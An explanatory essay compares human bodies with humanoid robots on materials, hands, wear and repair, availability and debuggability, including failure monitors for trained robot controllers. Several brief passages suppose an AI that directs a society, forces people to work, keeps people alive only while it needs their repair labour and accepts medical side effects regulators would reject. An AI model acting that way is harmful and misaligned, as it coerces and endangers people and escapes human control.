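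Weak bonds are useful too. An enzyme holds two molecules together, changes shape around them while they react, and then releases them, which would be harder if it gripped them with strong bonds. Cells can also break down a damaged protein and reuse its amino acids, whereas a broken diamond part would be very hard to recycle. A biorobot designer would therefore have reason to strengthen its skeleton but leave most of its enzymes soft.

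### What evolution could not reach

If better materials are possible, animals lack them partly because evolution searches blindly, one step at a time, as it did when it left the giraffe with its roundabout nerve. Yudkowsky's example is the wheel and its bearing, each of which is useless without the other. He recalled only three known cases of freely rotating wheels in biology, two of them molecular (the rotor that drives a bacterium's tail and an enzyme that makes ATP). He suspects that evolving the ability to make diamond would also take several simultaneous changes.

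Selection also does little to improve a part that isn't the one failing. Stronger bones would hardly help an animal whose muscles tear first, so bones evolve to be only about as strong as is useful given the rest of the body. This may explain why animals' parts work together so well. Selection acts on whole animals rather than single bones or muscles, so it should produce moderately good parts that suit each other, which is roughly what Burden and colleagues found.

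Every intermediate form in evolution also has to survive. An engineer can learn from ten prototypes that fall over, but an animal that can't stand probably leaves no descendants. Burden and colleagues point out that this limits experimentation from one generation to the next. They add that improvements can't pass from one lineage to another. A cheetah can't inherit a better leg from a cockroach, while engineers can copy an improvement from one robot to another.

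A body must also grow from a single cell, repair itself and contain everything it needs to reproduce, which rules out many good materials. Making carbon fibre, for example, requires temperatures above 1,000°C, which no tissue could survive. An intelligent designer could avoid evolution's blind search, but a biorobot that still had to grow would be limited to much the same materials. Machines can be designed and don't have to grow, but they have been through far fewer generations. Burden and colleagues estimate that animals have had between a thousand and ten million times as many. They are still optimistic about robots, because robots have improved much faster than animals did.

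### The hand

For most physical work, hands matter more than running, and they combine the advantages of living parts. The fingers and thumb are usually counted as having about twenty degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Many of the muscles that control them are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons, which keeps the hand slim. The hand also contains thousands of touch receptors. To do the same job, a robot hand needs enough motors, sensors and wiring without becoming too bulky or fragile to use.

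In a conversation with Cotra, Lee says that dancing, which people find difficult, is fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics". Picking something up without crushing it is harder, since the robot has to apply exactly the right force.

Rodney Brooks is an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much investors and technology companies spend on training them. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's conversation, understands his argument to be that robots lack the sensors to record the signals that guide a human hand, so nobody can collect the data from which they would learn. A video of someone threading a needle shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press.

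The figures in Burden's supplement suggest that robots lack enough touch sensors. Individual strain gauges are already more sensitive than living receptors, but a typical robot has fewer than a hundred mechanical sensors, while a human hand has 17,000 light-touch receptors. Putting thousands of sensors into a soft surface that people or machines will bump into all day is difficult, but no known law of physics prevents it. So Brooks could be right about the robots of 2025, but that wouldn't mean machines can never match a hand. He expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years' time, though he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people.

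Collier also reports a reply to Brooks, that a machine may not need human touch if it has other senses. Cameras in self-driving cars can't do everything an eye does, but lidar and radar (which measure distance with light and radio waves) make up for it. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Self-driving cars are a good precedent, since even Lee, who doubts that robots will soon replace people, says the driverless-taxi company Waymo basically has working technology. But a car's sensors all have a view of the road, whereas a finger that closes around a cable hides the point of contact from any sensor outside the hand. The substitute for touch would have to be inside the fingertip, for example a small camera that films the soft surface as it deforms.

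Cotra suspects that poor brains limit today's robots more than poor bodies do. A capable AI would supply the brain, so if she is right, it could do useful work with the thousands of humanoids that factories already make. If Brooks is right, it would first have to develop better hands, and would have a reason to use human ones in the meantime. Remote control offers a partial test. If a skilled person can do a job through a robot's hands, the hardware is good enough for that job and only the control is missing. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the problem might be that the operator can't feel what the hands touch, rather than that the hands can't make the right movements.

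Robot hands still seemed to lag behind robot legs in 2026. The Games that produced the sprint records also included warehouse work and factory-style assembly, but all four human records that Live Science lists were for running or jumping. ABC News reported that, during the event, the official newspaper People's Daily described housekeeping and care robots as still in a "pilot and validation phase". Roboticists told Popa that they consider folding laundry far harder than running fast on a known course. Sports results attract more publicity than assembly does, and none of these reports measures what the best robot hand can do. Still, they suggest that a year of very rapid progress in running didn't bring equal progress in handling objects.

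How useful a human hand is to an AI depends on the job. A forklift can move a crate without fingers. Splicing a cable in a crawl space requires nearly everything a hand can do, unless someone replaces the splice with a connector that a simple gripper can push into place.

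## Wear, healing and spare parts

Splicing cable wears out both human and robot hands. A human hand repairs most of that wear by itself, while a robot hand stays worn until someone fits new parts. How much this favours living bodies depends on how often machines break and how much labour each repair takes.

### How a body maintains itself

An adult can replace roughly 300 grams of protein a day, three or four times as much as most people eat, because cells reuse the amino acids from the proteins they break down. By textbook estimates, this takes between a tenth and a fifth of the energy a resting body uses, or at most about half a kilowatt-hour a day for the labourer.

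Bone renews itself too. Some cells dissolve old bone while others lay down new bone, which replaces about a tenth of an adult's skeleton each year and removes small cracks before they spread. After a fracture, bone cells bridge the gap within weeks or months. Skin wounds heal in stages. Blood clots within minutes, immune cells clear away bacteria and dead tissue, skin cells spread across the wound, and other cells fill it with collagen, which they keep rearranging for months. The scar ends up about four fifths as strong as the original skin.

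Muscles and bones also grow stronger with use, as long as the body gets enough food and rest. Heavy lifting prompts muscle fibres to add protein, and bones thicken where they carry a load. Burden and colleagues cite a limit of about 40 kilometres a day for people who run every day for 100 days, which they attribute to how fast the body can take in fuel. A runner at that limit covers about 4,000 kilometres in total, so their legs must repair themselves about as fast as the running damages them.

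The main drawback of this upkeep is the time it takes. Sleep alone takes about a third of every day, and illness adds to that. Some tissues barely heal. The cartilage in joints has no blood supply and few cells, so adults hardly replace it. When a knee wears out completely, a surgeon can replace it with a joint of metal and plastic. A severed nerve in the arm regrows by about a millimetre a day, and nerves in the spinal cord hardly reconnect. Repair also gets worse with age, and an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years.

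Employees work about 1,800 hours a year on average in the United States and about 1,350 in Germany. Over forty years that comes to about 72,000 and 54,000 hours, though many people in physically demanding jobs stop sooner.

### How a machine wears out

In a machine, gear teeth rub and pit until the joint becomes loose, and cables crack where they bend. Batteries hold less charge as they age, and many lose a fifth of their capacity within one or two thousand charges. Bearings suffer from metal fatigue, and engineers estimate the life of a ball bearing with a standard formula:

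life in revolutions = 1 million × (C ÷ P)³

P is the load on the bearing, and C is the load at which nine out of ten bearings survive a million revolutions. Doubling the load therefore cuts the bearing's life to an eighth. Heavy loads that would strengthen a muscle only wear a bearing out sooner.

Wear is a particular problem in robot hands. In early trials of a hand made by the electronics company Xiaomi, tendon cords, springs and sleeves failed before 10,000 repetitions, according to BestHub. Later versions lasted 150,000. Honda says its robot hand has completed more than 450,000 test cycles, 24,000 of them while lifting a 5-kilogram weight. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist, reports that Reflex Robotics is aiming for joints that can bend 20 million times.

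To convert these numbers into working hours, suppose a robot sorts packages and closes its hand once for each. *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, from heise online, describes a contest in which a humanoid called Figure 03 took 2.83 seconds per package over a ten-hour shift and a human intern took 2.79.

| Hand or joint | Cycles | Hours at 2.83 seconds a cycle |
|---|---|---|
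| Xiaomi's early hand | under 10,000 | under 8 |
| Xiaomi's later hand | 150,000 | 118 |
| Honda's hand | over 450,000 | over 354 |
| Reflex Robotics' target | 20 million | 15,700 |

The tests differ in load and movement, and Honda's figure is the length of its test, not the time to failure. Still, 354 hours is only about nine weeks of full-time work. A person who kept up the intern's pace for 72,000 hours would handle about 93 million packages. Many people would injure their tendons long before that, but human hands commonly last through decades of varied work.

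When a machine wears out, a technician has to notice the problem, find the failing part and replace it. Sensors can give early warning. According to Autocar Professional's *A1-driven predictive maintenance helps BMW Regensburg plant function optimally*, software at the plant monitors the carriers that move cars through assembly for signs such as irregular power consumption. A technician can then remove a faulty carrier before it stops the line. Replacing a part can be quick if the designers planned for it. BestHub describes another robot hand with a quick-release mechanism that lets someone replace a tendon in under ten minutes.

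### Humanoids on the job

The most detailed factory report, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, comes from the robot's maker, Figure AI, and describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, an earlier model, placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

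The forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to provide three kinds of wrist movement in a small space without overheating, and it contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For Figure 03, the company removed that board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. A manufacturer can correct a weak wrist in every later robot, whereas a person's sprained wrist heals with the same weaknesses in its design.

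Figure AI says there were "minimal hardware failures" but doesn't say how many. Assembly Magazine pointed out that the company also didn't say how well the robots met their targets, which included zero human interventions per shift. The 1,250 hours equal 125 shifts, or about 25 weeks, which is close to the six months of daily running that the company describes. But Figure AI delivered more than one robot and doesn't say how the hours were split between them. BMW was satisfied enough to plan a logistics job for Figure 03, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*.

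The carmaker Xpeng spent a year trying to use its humanoid, IRON, to tighten screws on its assembly line, which it considered the easiest human job to replace. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) reports that the company gave up because the robot performed worse than employees, especially on cost, as repairs and replacements were expensive. Xpeng had reason to want the trial to succeed, so this failure is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's report of its own success. Tesla may have had similar trouble. Tom's Hardware relayed a supply-chain report that Tesla stopped buying parts for its Optimus humanoid in 2025, partly because joint motors overheated and transmissions wore out too soon.

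Robots have since run for longer without a break. In May 2026, three Figure 03 robots took turns sorting packages for 200 hours. The company reported no failures, although the robots dropped or misplaced some packages. When one robot's four-hour battery ran low, another took over while it charged. Together they handled 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds, the pace of a single robot, so the test covered about 200 hours of robot work, or 67 hours per robot.

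A run without failures sets a lower limit on the average time between failures. If failures occur at a steady rate, a robot that averaged less than 67 hours between them would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through 200 hours without one. So the test makes it unlikely that Figure 03 breaks down every two days of continuous work, but it could still break down every week.

Some stoppages don't involve a broken part. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which six humanoids made by the Chinese company AGIBOT worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished, one walked out of the shop after meeting a full rubbish bin it couldn't get around, and one couldn't stock the shelves. Better control might have helped the two that failed, but new parts would not have.

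### Availability

Engineers combine the frequency of breakdowns with the length of repairs in a measure called availability, the share of time that a machine is fit to work:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a machine works before it stops and needs repair. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to get the machine working again, including the wait for the technician and the part.

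Factories typically expect a welding cell with an established industrial arm to be available at least 99.99% of the time. If repairs take four hours on average, the cell must run for about 40,000 hours between failures, or more than four and a half years without stopping.

No maker of humanoids has published a mean time between failures, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. But IIoT World reports that AGIBOT puts downtime below 4% for its G2 robot, which works around the clock loading tablets into test stations at a factory in Nanchang. If all the downtime were four-hour repairs, 4% would mean one failure every 96 hours of operation. G2 has also run for more than 140 hours without stopping, so the true average may be longer.

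For a person, illness can count as a failure. Full-time workers in the United States miss about 3% of their usual hours because of illness, injury and family obligations. That is 60 of every 2,000 scheduled hours, or seven and a half eight-hour days. If each absence lasts two days, a person works an average of a little over 500 hours between absences.

| | Time between failures | Time to repair | Availability | Hours worked a year |
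|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | 40,000 hours | 4 hours | 99.99% | 8,760 |
| AGIBOT's G2 | 96 hours | 4 hours | 96% | 8,410 |
| Human worker | 517 hours | 16 hours | 97% of scheduled time | 1,800 |

The person fails less often than the humanoid and is almost equally available during a shift. But the person works only during shifts, so the humanoid could work more than four times as many hours a year. Longer shifts would narrow this gap but not close it. Someone who worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, would work about 3,700 hours a year, but probably couldn't keep that up for long.

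Robots also wear out sooner. Agility plans on a five-year life for its humanoid, Digit, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). A robot with that lifespan and G2's downtime would work 42,000 hours, about as many as an American employee works in 23 years.

A robot that could otherwise run all year would need to be in working order only 21% of the time to match a person's 1,800 hours a year. Even a robot that spent every second week at the repair shop would be available half the time. The time robots lose to breakdowns is therefore a weak reason to prefer people, though the labour and parts needed for repairs are a stronger one.

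### Lee's argument about repair

In *Asterisk*, Lee argues that building a working prototype isn't the main barrier to replacing people. He says a robot wouldn't be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had ground down. Even after someone builds a prototype with every human ability, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

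Lee's example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches at four miles an hour. He saw it at George Mason University six years before the conversation, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He suspects the reasons are a combination of thin profits, the human labour that maintenance requires, and the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair.

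Lee admits that he doesn't know exactly why Starship didn't grow faster, and weak demand for delivered lunches could also have slowed its growth. Xpeng's trial supports him better, because the company itself blamed repair and replacement costs. People also still do the repairs. *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a van that the Japanese company GMO uses to bring an engineer to broken-down humanoids.

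Lee concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing or replacing them. He doubts that a thousand would be enough, because he thinks it would take tens of millions of people to sustain a society that an AI directed.

### When robots can repair robots

Whether such a fleet could maintain itself depends on how much repair labour each hour of robot work creates. Call this number r. If robots do the repairs, that work wears them out as well, so it counts towards the total. In 100 hours of robot work, 100 × r hours go on repairs, and the rest is left for other jobs:

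share of robot work left for other jobs = 1 − r

If r is 0.05, the fleet can spend 95% of its working time on other jobs. At 0.5 it can spend half, and at 0.9 only a tenth. At 1 or above, the fleet can't keep itself running even if it does nothing but repairs.

Suppose, as in Lee's concession, that each robot breaks down after a week of continuous running, or 168 hours. An eight-hour repair gives an r of 8 ÷ 168, or about 0.05. If robots took five times as long as a skilled technician, r would rise to 0.24, which would still leave three quarters of their time for other jobs. Now suppose that each breakdown with an eight-hour repair puts a robot out of action for a full day. The fleet's availability is then 87.5%, and an AI that wanted 1,000 robots working on other jobs at any moment would need:

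1,000 ÷ (0.875 × 0.952) = 1,200 robots

That surplus is manageable, and the proportion is the same for a fleet of ten million. Fleet size matters much more if people do the repairs. At eight hours per robot per week, a thousand robots need about 200 full-time technicians, and ten million need about two million. An AI with a large fleet that depended on human technicians would therefore still have a reason to keep many people alive. It would lose that reason if the robots could repair themselves.

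Agility's prices give a rough idea of r today. Customers who buy a Digit outright for about $200,000 will also pay about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. If the whole annual fee were spent on technicians at an assumed $60 an hour, it would buy 600 hours of repairs. That would make r 0.3 for a robot that worked 2,000 hours a year and 0.075 for one that worked 8,000. The true values should be lower because the fee also covers software, unless Agility charges less than the work costs. This is possible, since the company had an operating loss of $140 million on sales of $1.8 million in 2025.

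These estimates are for repairs by human technicians. A robot would need good hands to rebuild a crowded forearm, the part that failed most at BMW. If designers built the robot from modules that unplug, even a clumsy robot could swap them. Quick swaps can keep even a very fragile machine working most of the time. Xiaomi's early hand would have lasted less than eight hours at the package-sorting pace, but if each repair took ten minutes, r could be as low as 0.02. However, the robot would use up at least three sets of replacement parts a day.

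Lee's concession therefore holds for labour as long as robots can do the repairs and r stays well below one. The robots also need a supply of new motors, bearings and tendons, and the labour to make them must come out of the same 1 − r. Distance makes repairs harder too. Lee points out that jobs at a mine in Chile need someone at that mine, and the same would be true of repairs there.

### Machines that heal

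Some machines can already repair a little of their own damage. In 2025, engineers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln presented a soft artificial muscle that can seal a puncture. The puncture joins droplets of liquid metal in a silicone layer into a new electrical path, which the system detects. It then sends more current along that path, heating the muscle until a plastic layer melts and seals the hole. Afterwards, more current breaks the path so that the muscle can detect the next puncture. The repair resembles a cut closing, but the muscle can't replace lost material or grow stronger with use, and this method wouldn't restore a worn gear.

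Another approach is to replace whole parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University from identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can extend to 43, and connects to other bars with magnets at both ends. The researchers use "robot metabolism" to mean that a robot grows and repairs itself by taking in parts and discarding old ones, with no outside help except energy, more parts, and other robots of the same kind.

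In one experiment, a pyramid of six bars used a seventh as a walking stick. Each bar is programmed to let go when its battery runs low, which the researchers compare to programmed cell death. The robot attached itself to a replacement bar lying on the ground and dropped the "dead" one, which rolled away down a slope. It then toppled twice to get into position, picked up the new bar and was walking again a little over six minutes after the sequence began.

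In other tests, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart at their magnetic joints. Some reassembled themselves, but other attempts failed, sometimes with the bars rolling away. The joints are meant to separate before the bars break, so these robots were recovering from damage that their design allows for.

A person steered the robots from a keyboard in every physical experiment, and the replacement experiment needed a sloping floor. The bars have no sensors to guide their own assembly, and the robots do little except crawl and join up. Wyder and colleagues describe practical uses as "distant but inevitable", and hope to build robots from millions of microscopic modules.

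Better software and engineering could plausibly solve the problems of control and size, but raw materials are a harder problem. A body makes new cells from food, while these robots can only use finished bars that someone else has built, each containing more than $200 of materials. The "dead" bar in the experiment had only run out of power, and a charger would have fixed it.

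## Finding and fixing faults

Someone has to find out what is wrong with a robot before choosing between a new part and a charger. *Debuggability* is how easily someone can observe a fault, trace it to a cause, correct it and check the result. It affects a worker's cost mainly by making repairs shorter or longer. In a self-repairing fleet whose robots each break down once a week, eight-hour repairs leave 95% of working time for other jobs. If finding each fault took another 40 hours, that share would fall to 71%.

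Engineers usually debug a machine by observing its state, reproducing the fault, isolating the cause, changing one thing, testing the result, and copying the fix to every unit that might have the same problem.

### A weak grip

Suppose a robot keeps dropping tools because its grip is weak. A technician starts with the log, which records the current in each motor, the angle of each joint and the temperature of the forearm. To reproduce the fault, the technician has the hand squeeze a force gauge twenty times. If the motors draw normal current but the fingers press too lightly, force is being lost between the motors and the fingertips, perhaps in a stretched tendon cord. If the current is low, the fault is more likely in the motor's electronics or the software that limits the current.

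The technician can also fit a forearm from a working robot. If the grip recovers, the fault was in the old forearm. Replacing the cord and repeating the twenty squeezes might then take less than an hour. If the software is at fault, the manufacturer can send a corrected version to every robot overnight. A new cord design takes longer, because someone has to install it in each robot.

Real faults are often harder to diagnose. A log contains only what the designers decided to measure, and a connector that comes loose when warm may work perfectly when tested on the bench.

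If a person has a weak grip, a doctor can measure it with a similar gauge and ask questions. If the patient says that the thumb and first two fingers tingle at night, the fault is probably in the median nerve, which runs through a narrow tunnel in the wrist. A robot can provide such a clue only if someone fitted the right sensor beforehand. Patients' answers can mislead, though. A trapped nerve in the neck may cause symptoms only in the hand, and an AI that forced people to work would have to consider that some of them might be pretending.

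Isolating the cause is harder in a person. A weak hand could result from a fault in the wrist, elbow, neck or brain, or in a tendon, joint or muscle. Electrical tests can show where signals slow down along a nerve, but the doctor can't attach someone else's forearm to see whether the weakness disappears. The doctor can compare the hand with the patient's other one, but that hand may be naturally weaker or have the same disease.

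The doctor might then change one thing by prescribing a wrist splint, and wait several weeks. But the patient also rests and heals during that time, so an improvement doesn't prove that the splint worked. Researchers address this by comparing hundreds of treated and untreated people, which shows what works on average but not what is wrong with this patient's wrist. Surgeons can teach each other how to free a trapped nerve, but they still have to operate on each patient separately.

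Even so, doctors diagnose trapped nerves every day, and most patients improve after surgery. Many other faults never need a diagnosis. A strained forearm usually heals within weeks, and nobody has to know which fibres tore. The difficulty of debugging a body therefore matters only for faults that don't heal on their own.

### Why evolved bodies are hard to debug

A human arm has no design drawings because nobody designed it, and the genome is a poor substitute. The genome contains about 20,000 genes for proteins, along with sequences that control when cells use them, and an arm forms as cells respond to these and to one another. No stretch of DNA gives the route of the median nerve, which varies from person to person. An anatomy atlas shows what arms are usually like, but a doctor can't check a particular arm against it as a technician checks a machine part against its specification.

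Many parts of the body also serve several functions. Ibuprofen eases a sore wrist by reducing prostaglandins, signalling molecules that promote inflammation. Prostaglandins also help protect the stomach lining, so the drug can cause ulcers. Engineers try to avoid such connections, partly so they can change one component without considering all the others.

Compensation can hide a fault until it is severe. When some of the nerve cells that drive a muscle die, the surviving cells grow new branches and take over the dead cells' muscle fibres. A person's grip may stay close to normal until about half of those nerve cells are gone. A robot's controller also compensates, by sending more current to a motor with a stiff bearing, but the log records the extra current.

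Finally, if new software makes a robot's grip worse, an engineer can reload the old version, but a doctor can't return an arm to its condition before a treatment, and so can't try two treatments from exactly the same starting point.

### Radios, chips and an evolved circuit

These difficulties might come from living tissue itself, from its evolution, or from the methods people use to study it. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik blamed the methods. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. They would learn that some radios need a long metal object and that others, apparently identical, need a graphite one. After much argument, someone would finally discover the switch that determines which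 of the two matters.

These biologists could replace a burnt component, because it would look and smell burnt. They would probably fail if several adjustable components were slightly out of tune, because every part would look normal and every connection would be intact. A trained repairman could fix the radio because engineers have a standard language for describing circuits, with numbers for the properties that matter. Biologists draw diagrams of arrows between proteins, which they can rarely use to calculate anything. According to Lazebnik, the protein p53, which suppresses tumours, seemed more mysterious as the number of papers about it grew past 23,000.

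This was a thought experiment, so it doesn't prove that biologists would fail to fix a radio. Lazebnik rejected the idea that cells are too complex or too special for engineering methods, and expected them to seem simpler once biologists described them formally. The real radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram had gone missing, and even a designed machine is hard to repair without its documentation.

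Inspired by this essay, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor from early Apple and Atari machines. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough for a simulation to start up old video games. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and wire, which nobody can do with the neurons in a human brain.

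In one experiment, researchers removed each of a chip's transistors in turn and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These transistors do simple things such as adding, which the games depend on in different ways, so it would be wrong to conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong.

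Other methods were similarly misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. The analysis identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But the results didn't explain how the processor carries out an instruction, which engineering students learn from a textbook.

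The experiment shows that complete data aren't enough without the right concepts, even for a system much simpler than a brain. It can't show that evolution makes things hard to understand, because the chip was designed. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that watching games start up was a crude test, and that the effects of removing transistors would have been easier to interpret on a chip repeating one simple calculation. But the microscope images did lead to an accurate simulation, which could predict the effect of removing any transistor whether or not anyone understood why. An AI that wanted only to repair a body, not explain it, might find a sufficiently accurate simulation more useful than a theory.

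Twenty years earlier, Adrian Thompson had used a program that mimics evolution to design a circuit on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. A computer could rewrite the chip's connections, and 100 of its cells were available. The circuit had to give a high voltage for one of two tones and a low voltage for the other, without a clock to time them. The program started with 50 random configurations, tested each on the chip, and bred new ones from the better performers with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, which took less than three weeks, the best circuit made no visible errors.

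The circuit needed only 32 cells but was very hard to understand. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked well only within the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. Placing a 60-watt bulb near the chip caused errors, and so did opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When the same configuration ran on another part of the chip, its score dropped by about 7%.

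Later attempts to simulate the circuit or rebuild it from separate chips didn't produce a working copy, and the core of its timing mechanism remained unexplained. This is only one small circuit, but it shows that engineered hardware can also be hard to debug if evolution arranges the parts. So the fact that the human body is hard to understand is weak evidence against living tissue as a material.

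After the move, another 100 generations of evolution restored the circuit's perfect performance without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Partial understanding can also be useful. The later work showed that most of the circuit returns to a fixed state on every cycle of the input, so errors are unlikely to build up over months of use.

### The minimal cell and drug trials

If evolution is the problem, living things that people design should be easier to debug. The best test so far is JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a very small genome, which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2016. They started with a synthetic copy of a natural bacterium's genome, disrupted its genes to see which ones the cell could live without, and built a new chromosome from the rest. The new chromosome has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA.

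The researchers had chosen every gene in the cell, but they couldn't say what many of them did. They knew only the general type of function for 84 of the proteins, such as the kind of reaction the protein speeds up, and they knew nothing useful about another 65 or so. Together these made up a third of the cell's proteins, even though the researchers had already removed almost everything the cell could live without.

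That number has since fallen. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) started with 56 proteins whose functions were still unknown. They compared the proteins' sequences, and the three-dimensional shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, with databases. This gave them clues about 16 of the proteins, leaving 40, or 9% of the total, without any. The clues are predictions that still need laboratory tests. Five of the 16 proteins are puzzling because they look like enzymes or toxins that have lost the parts they would need to work, yet the cell dies or grows poorly without them.

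Several other genes resemble those that bacteria use to fight viruses, although this cell lives in a virus-free nutrient broth. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that some of these genes only seemed essential because disrupting them also disturbed the genes next to them. Similarly, a technician who cut a neighbouring wire while removing a part could wrongly conclude that the part was essential. However, this doesn't explain all the cases, and at least two of the genes probably have a second, unidentified function.

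The minimal cell is only partly designed, because its makers selected genes that had already evolved. Makers of biorobots would probably start the same way and inherit the same unknowns. *Mesoplasma florum*, a review of research on another very simple bacterium, reports that the rules of genome design are poorly understood and that most projects rely on trial and error.

Human bodies are far more complicated, and drug trials give a rough idea of how well people can predict the effect of changing one thing in them. Industry figures for 2011 to 2020 show that 52% of drugs passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Only 29% of those passed phase 2, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. About 58% of the remainder passed the larger phase 3 trials, and regulators approved 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted:

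0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.08

About one in twelve drugs that entered human trials was eventually approved, even though most had looked promising in cells and animals. The low success rate in phase 2 suggests that researchers often misidentify the cause of a disease, or that the body compensates for the change a drug makes.

These figures make medicine look worse than it is. Companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons, and they run trials mostly on problems that existing treatments don't solve. An AI that cared only about output might accept side effects that a regulator wouldn't. Drugs are more than twice as likely to succeed when genetic evidence from patients links the drug's target to the disease. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from not knowing what causes a disease, and better science could reduce that ignorance.

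### Robots with trained controllers

The robot with the stretched cord was easy to debug partly because we assumed that ordinary code controlled it. Many new robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers, so, like an evolved body, it has no design drawings. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the inner workings of these models as largely a black box. If such a robot's hand closes too early, a technician could replace every part of the hand and still not know why.

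Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, developed a way to diagnose this kind of fault. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the controller's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They named a feature, for example "gripper near bowl", only if the description was true almost every time the feature was active and also held in runs they had not used to choose it.

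Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or started to close too soon. If the feature for closing is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the controller started to close too soon. To check that such features affect movement, researchers forced them on one at a time in the model OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 movements, the robot's motion matched the feature's name in at least 92% of steps, up from 25% or less.

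A monitor can use the same features to raise an alarm when a run goes wrong. On another model, this monitor scored 0.991, where 1 means perfectly separating failures from successes and 0.5 is no better than chance. A monitor that used the controller's raw activity scored almost the same but gave twice as many false alarms. Knowing which error occurred should help engineers decide what to retrain, though the method doesn't repair anything itself.

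An alarm is more useful if it comes while the robot can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested this with 500 simulated runs of OpenVLA, about half of which failed. They restored saved moments from the simulation and let the controller try again from each one. This let them estimate when a run had passed the point of no return, after which no more than about one attempt in ten would succeed. Then they counted the alarms that came before that point, using runs they had kept out of training:

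| Predicted chance of failure that triggers the alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these settings would be good enough for an unsupervised warehouse. The strictest misses two thirds of the failures, and the most sensitive interrupts most of the runs that would have succeeded. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why progress is harder with robot controllers than with chatbots. A robot controller produces movements instead of readable words, and checking the effect of an internal change requires running the robot, which takes a lot of resources.

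A trained controller is therefore much harder to debug than the arm it moves, but it is far more accessible than a brain. Engineers can read every number in it, save it, copy it and run it again from the same moment, as Rogers and colleagues did. If retraining fixes the early closure but makes the robot drop cups, they can go back to the previous version. They can also use the trained controller to handle objects and ordinary code to check motor currents and temperatures, which keeps at least the mechanical faults easy to find.

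### AI tools for biology

AI is also making living things easier to understand. Evo 2, a model the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned patterns from the DNA of more than 100,000 species. It can distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy. That helps isolate a cause, though recognising a harmful mutation is easier than predicting all its effects on a body.

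Other systems design new biological parts. In 2025, researchers used AI to design proteins that block some of the toxins in snake venom, and these proteins protected mice from lethal doses. That year, another group used models related to Evo 2 to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs they selected for testing, 16 worked. A 5% success rate is good enough when each test is cheap and the working designs can multiply. However, the virus they used as a template has only 11 genes.

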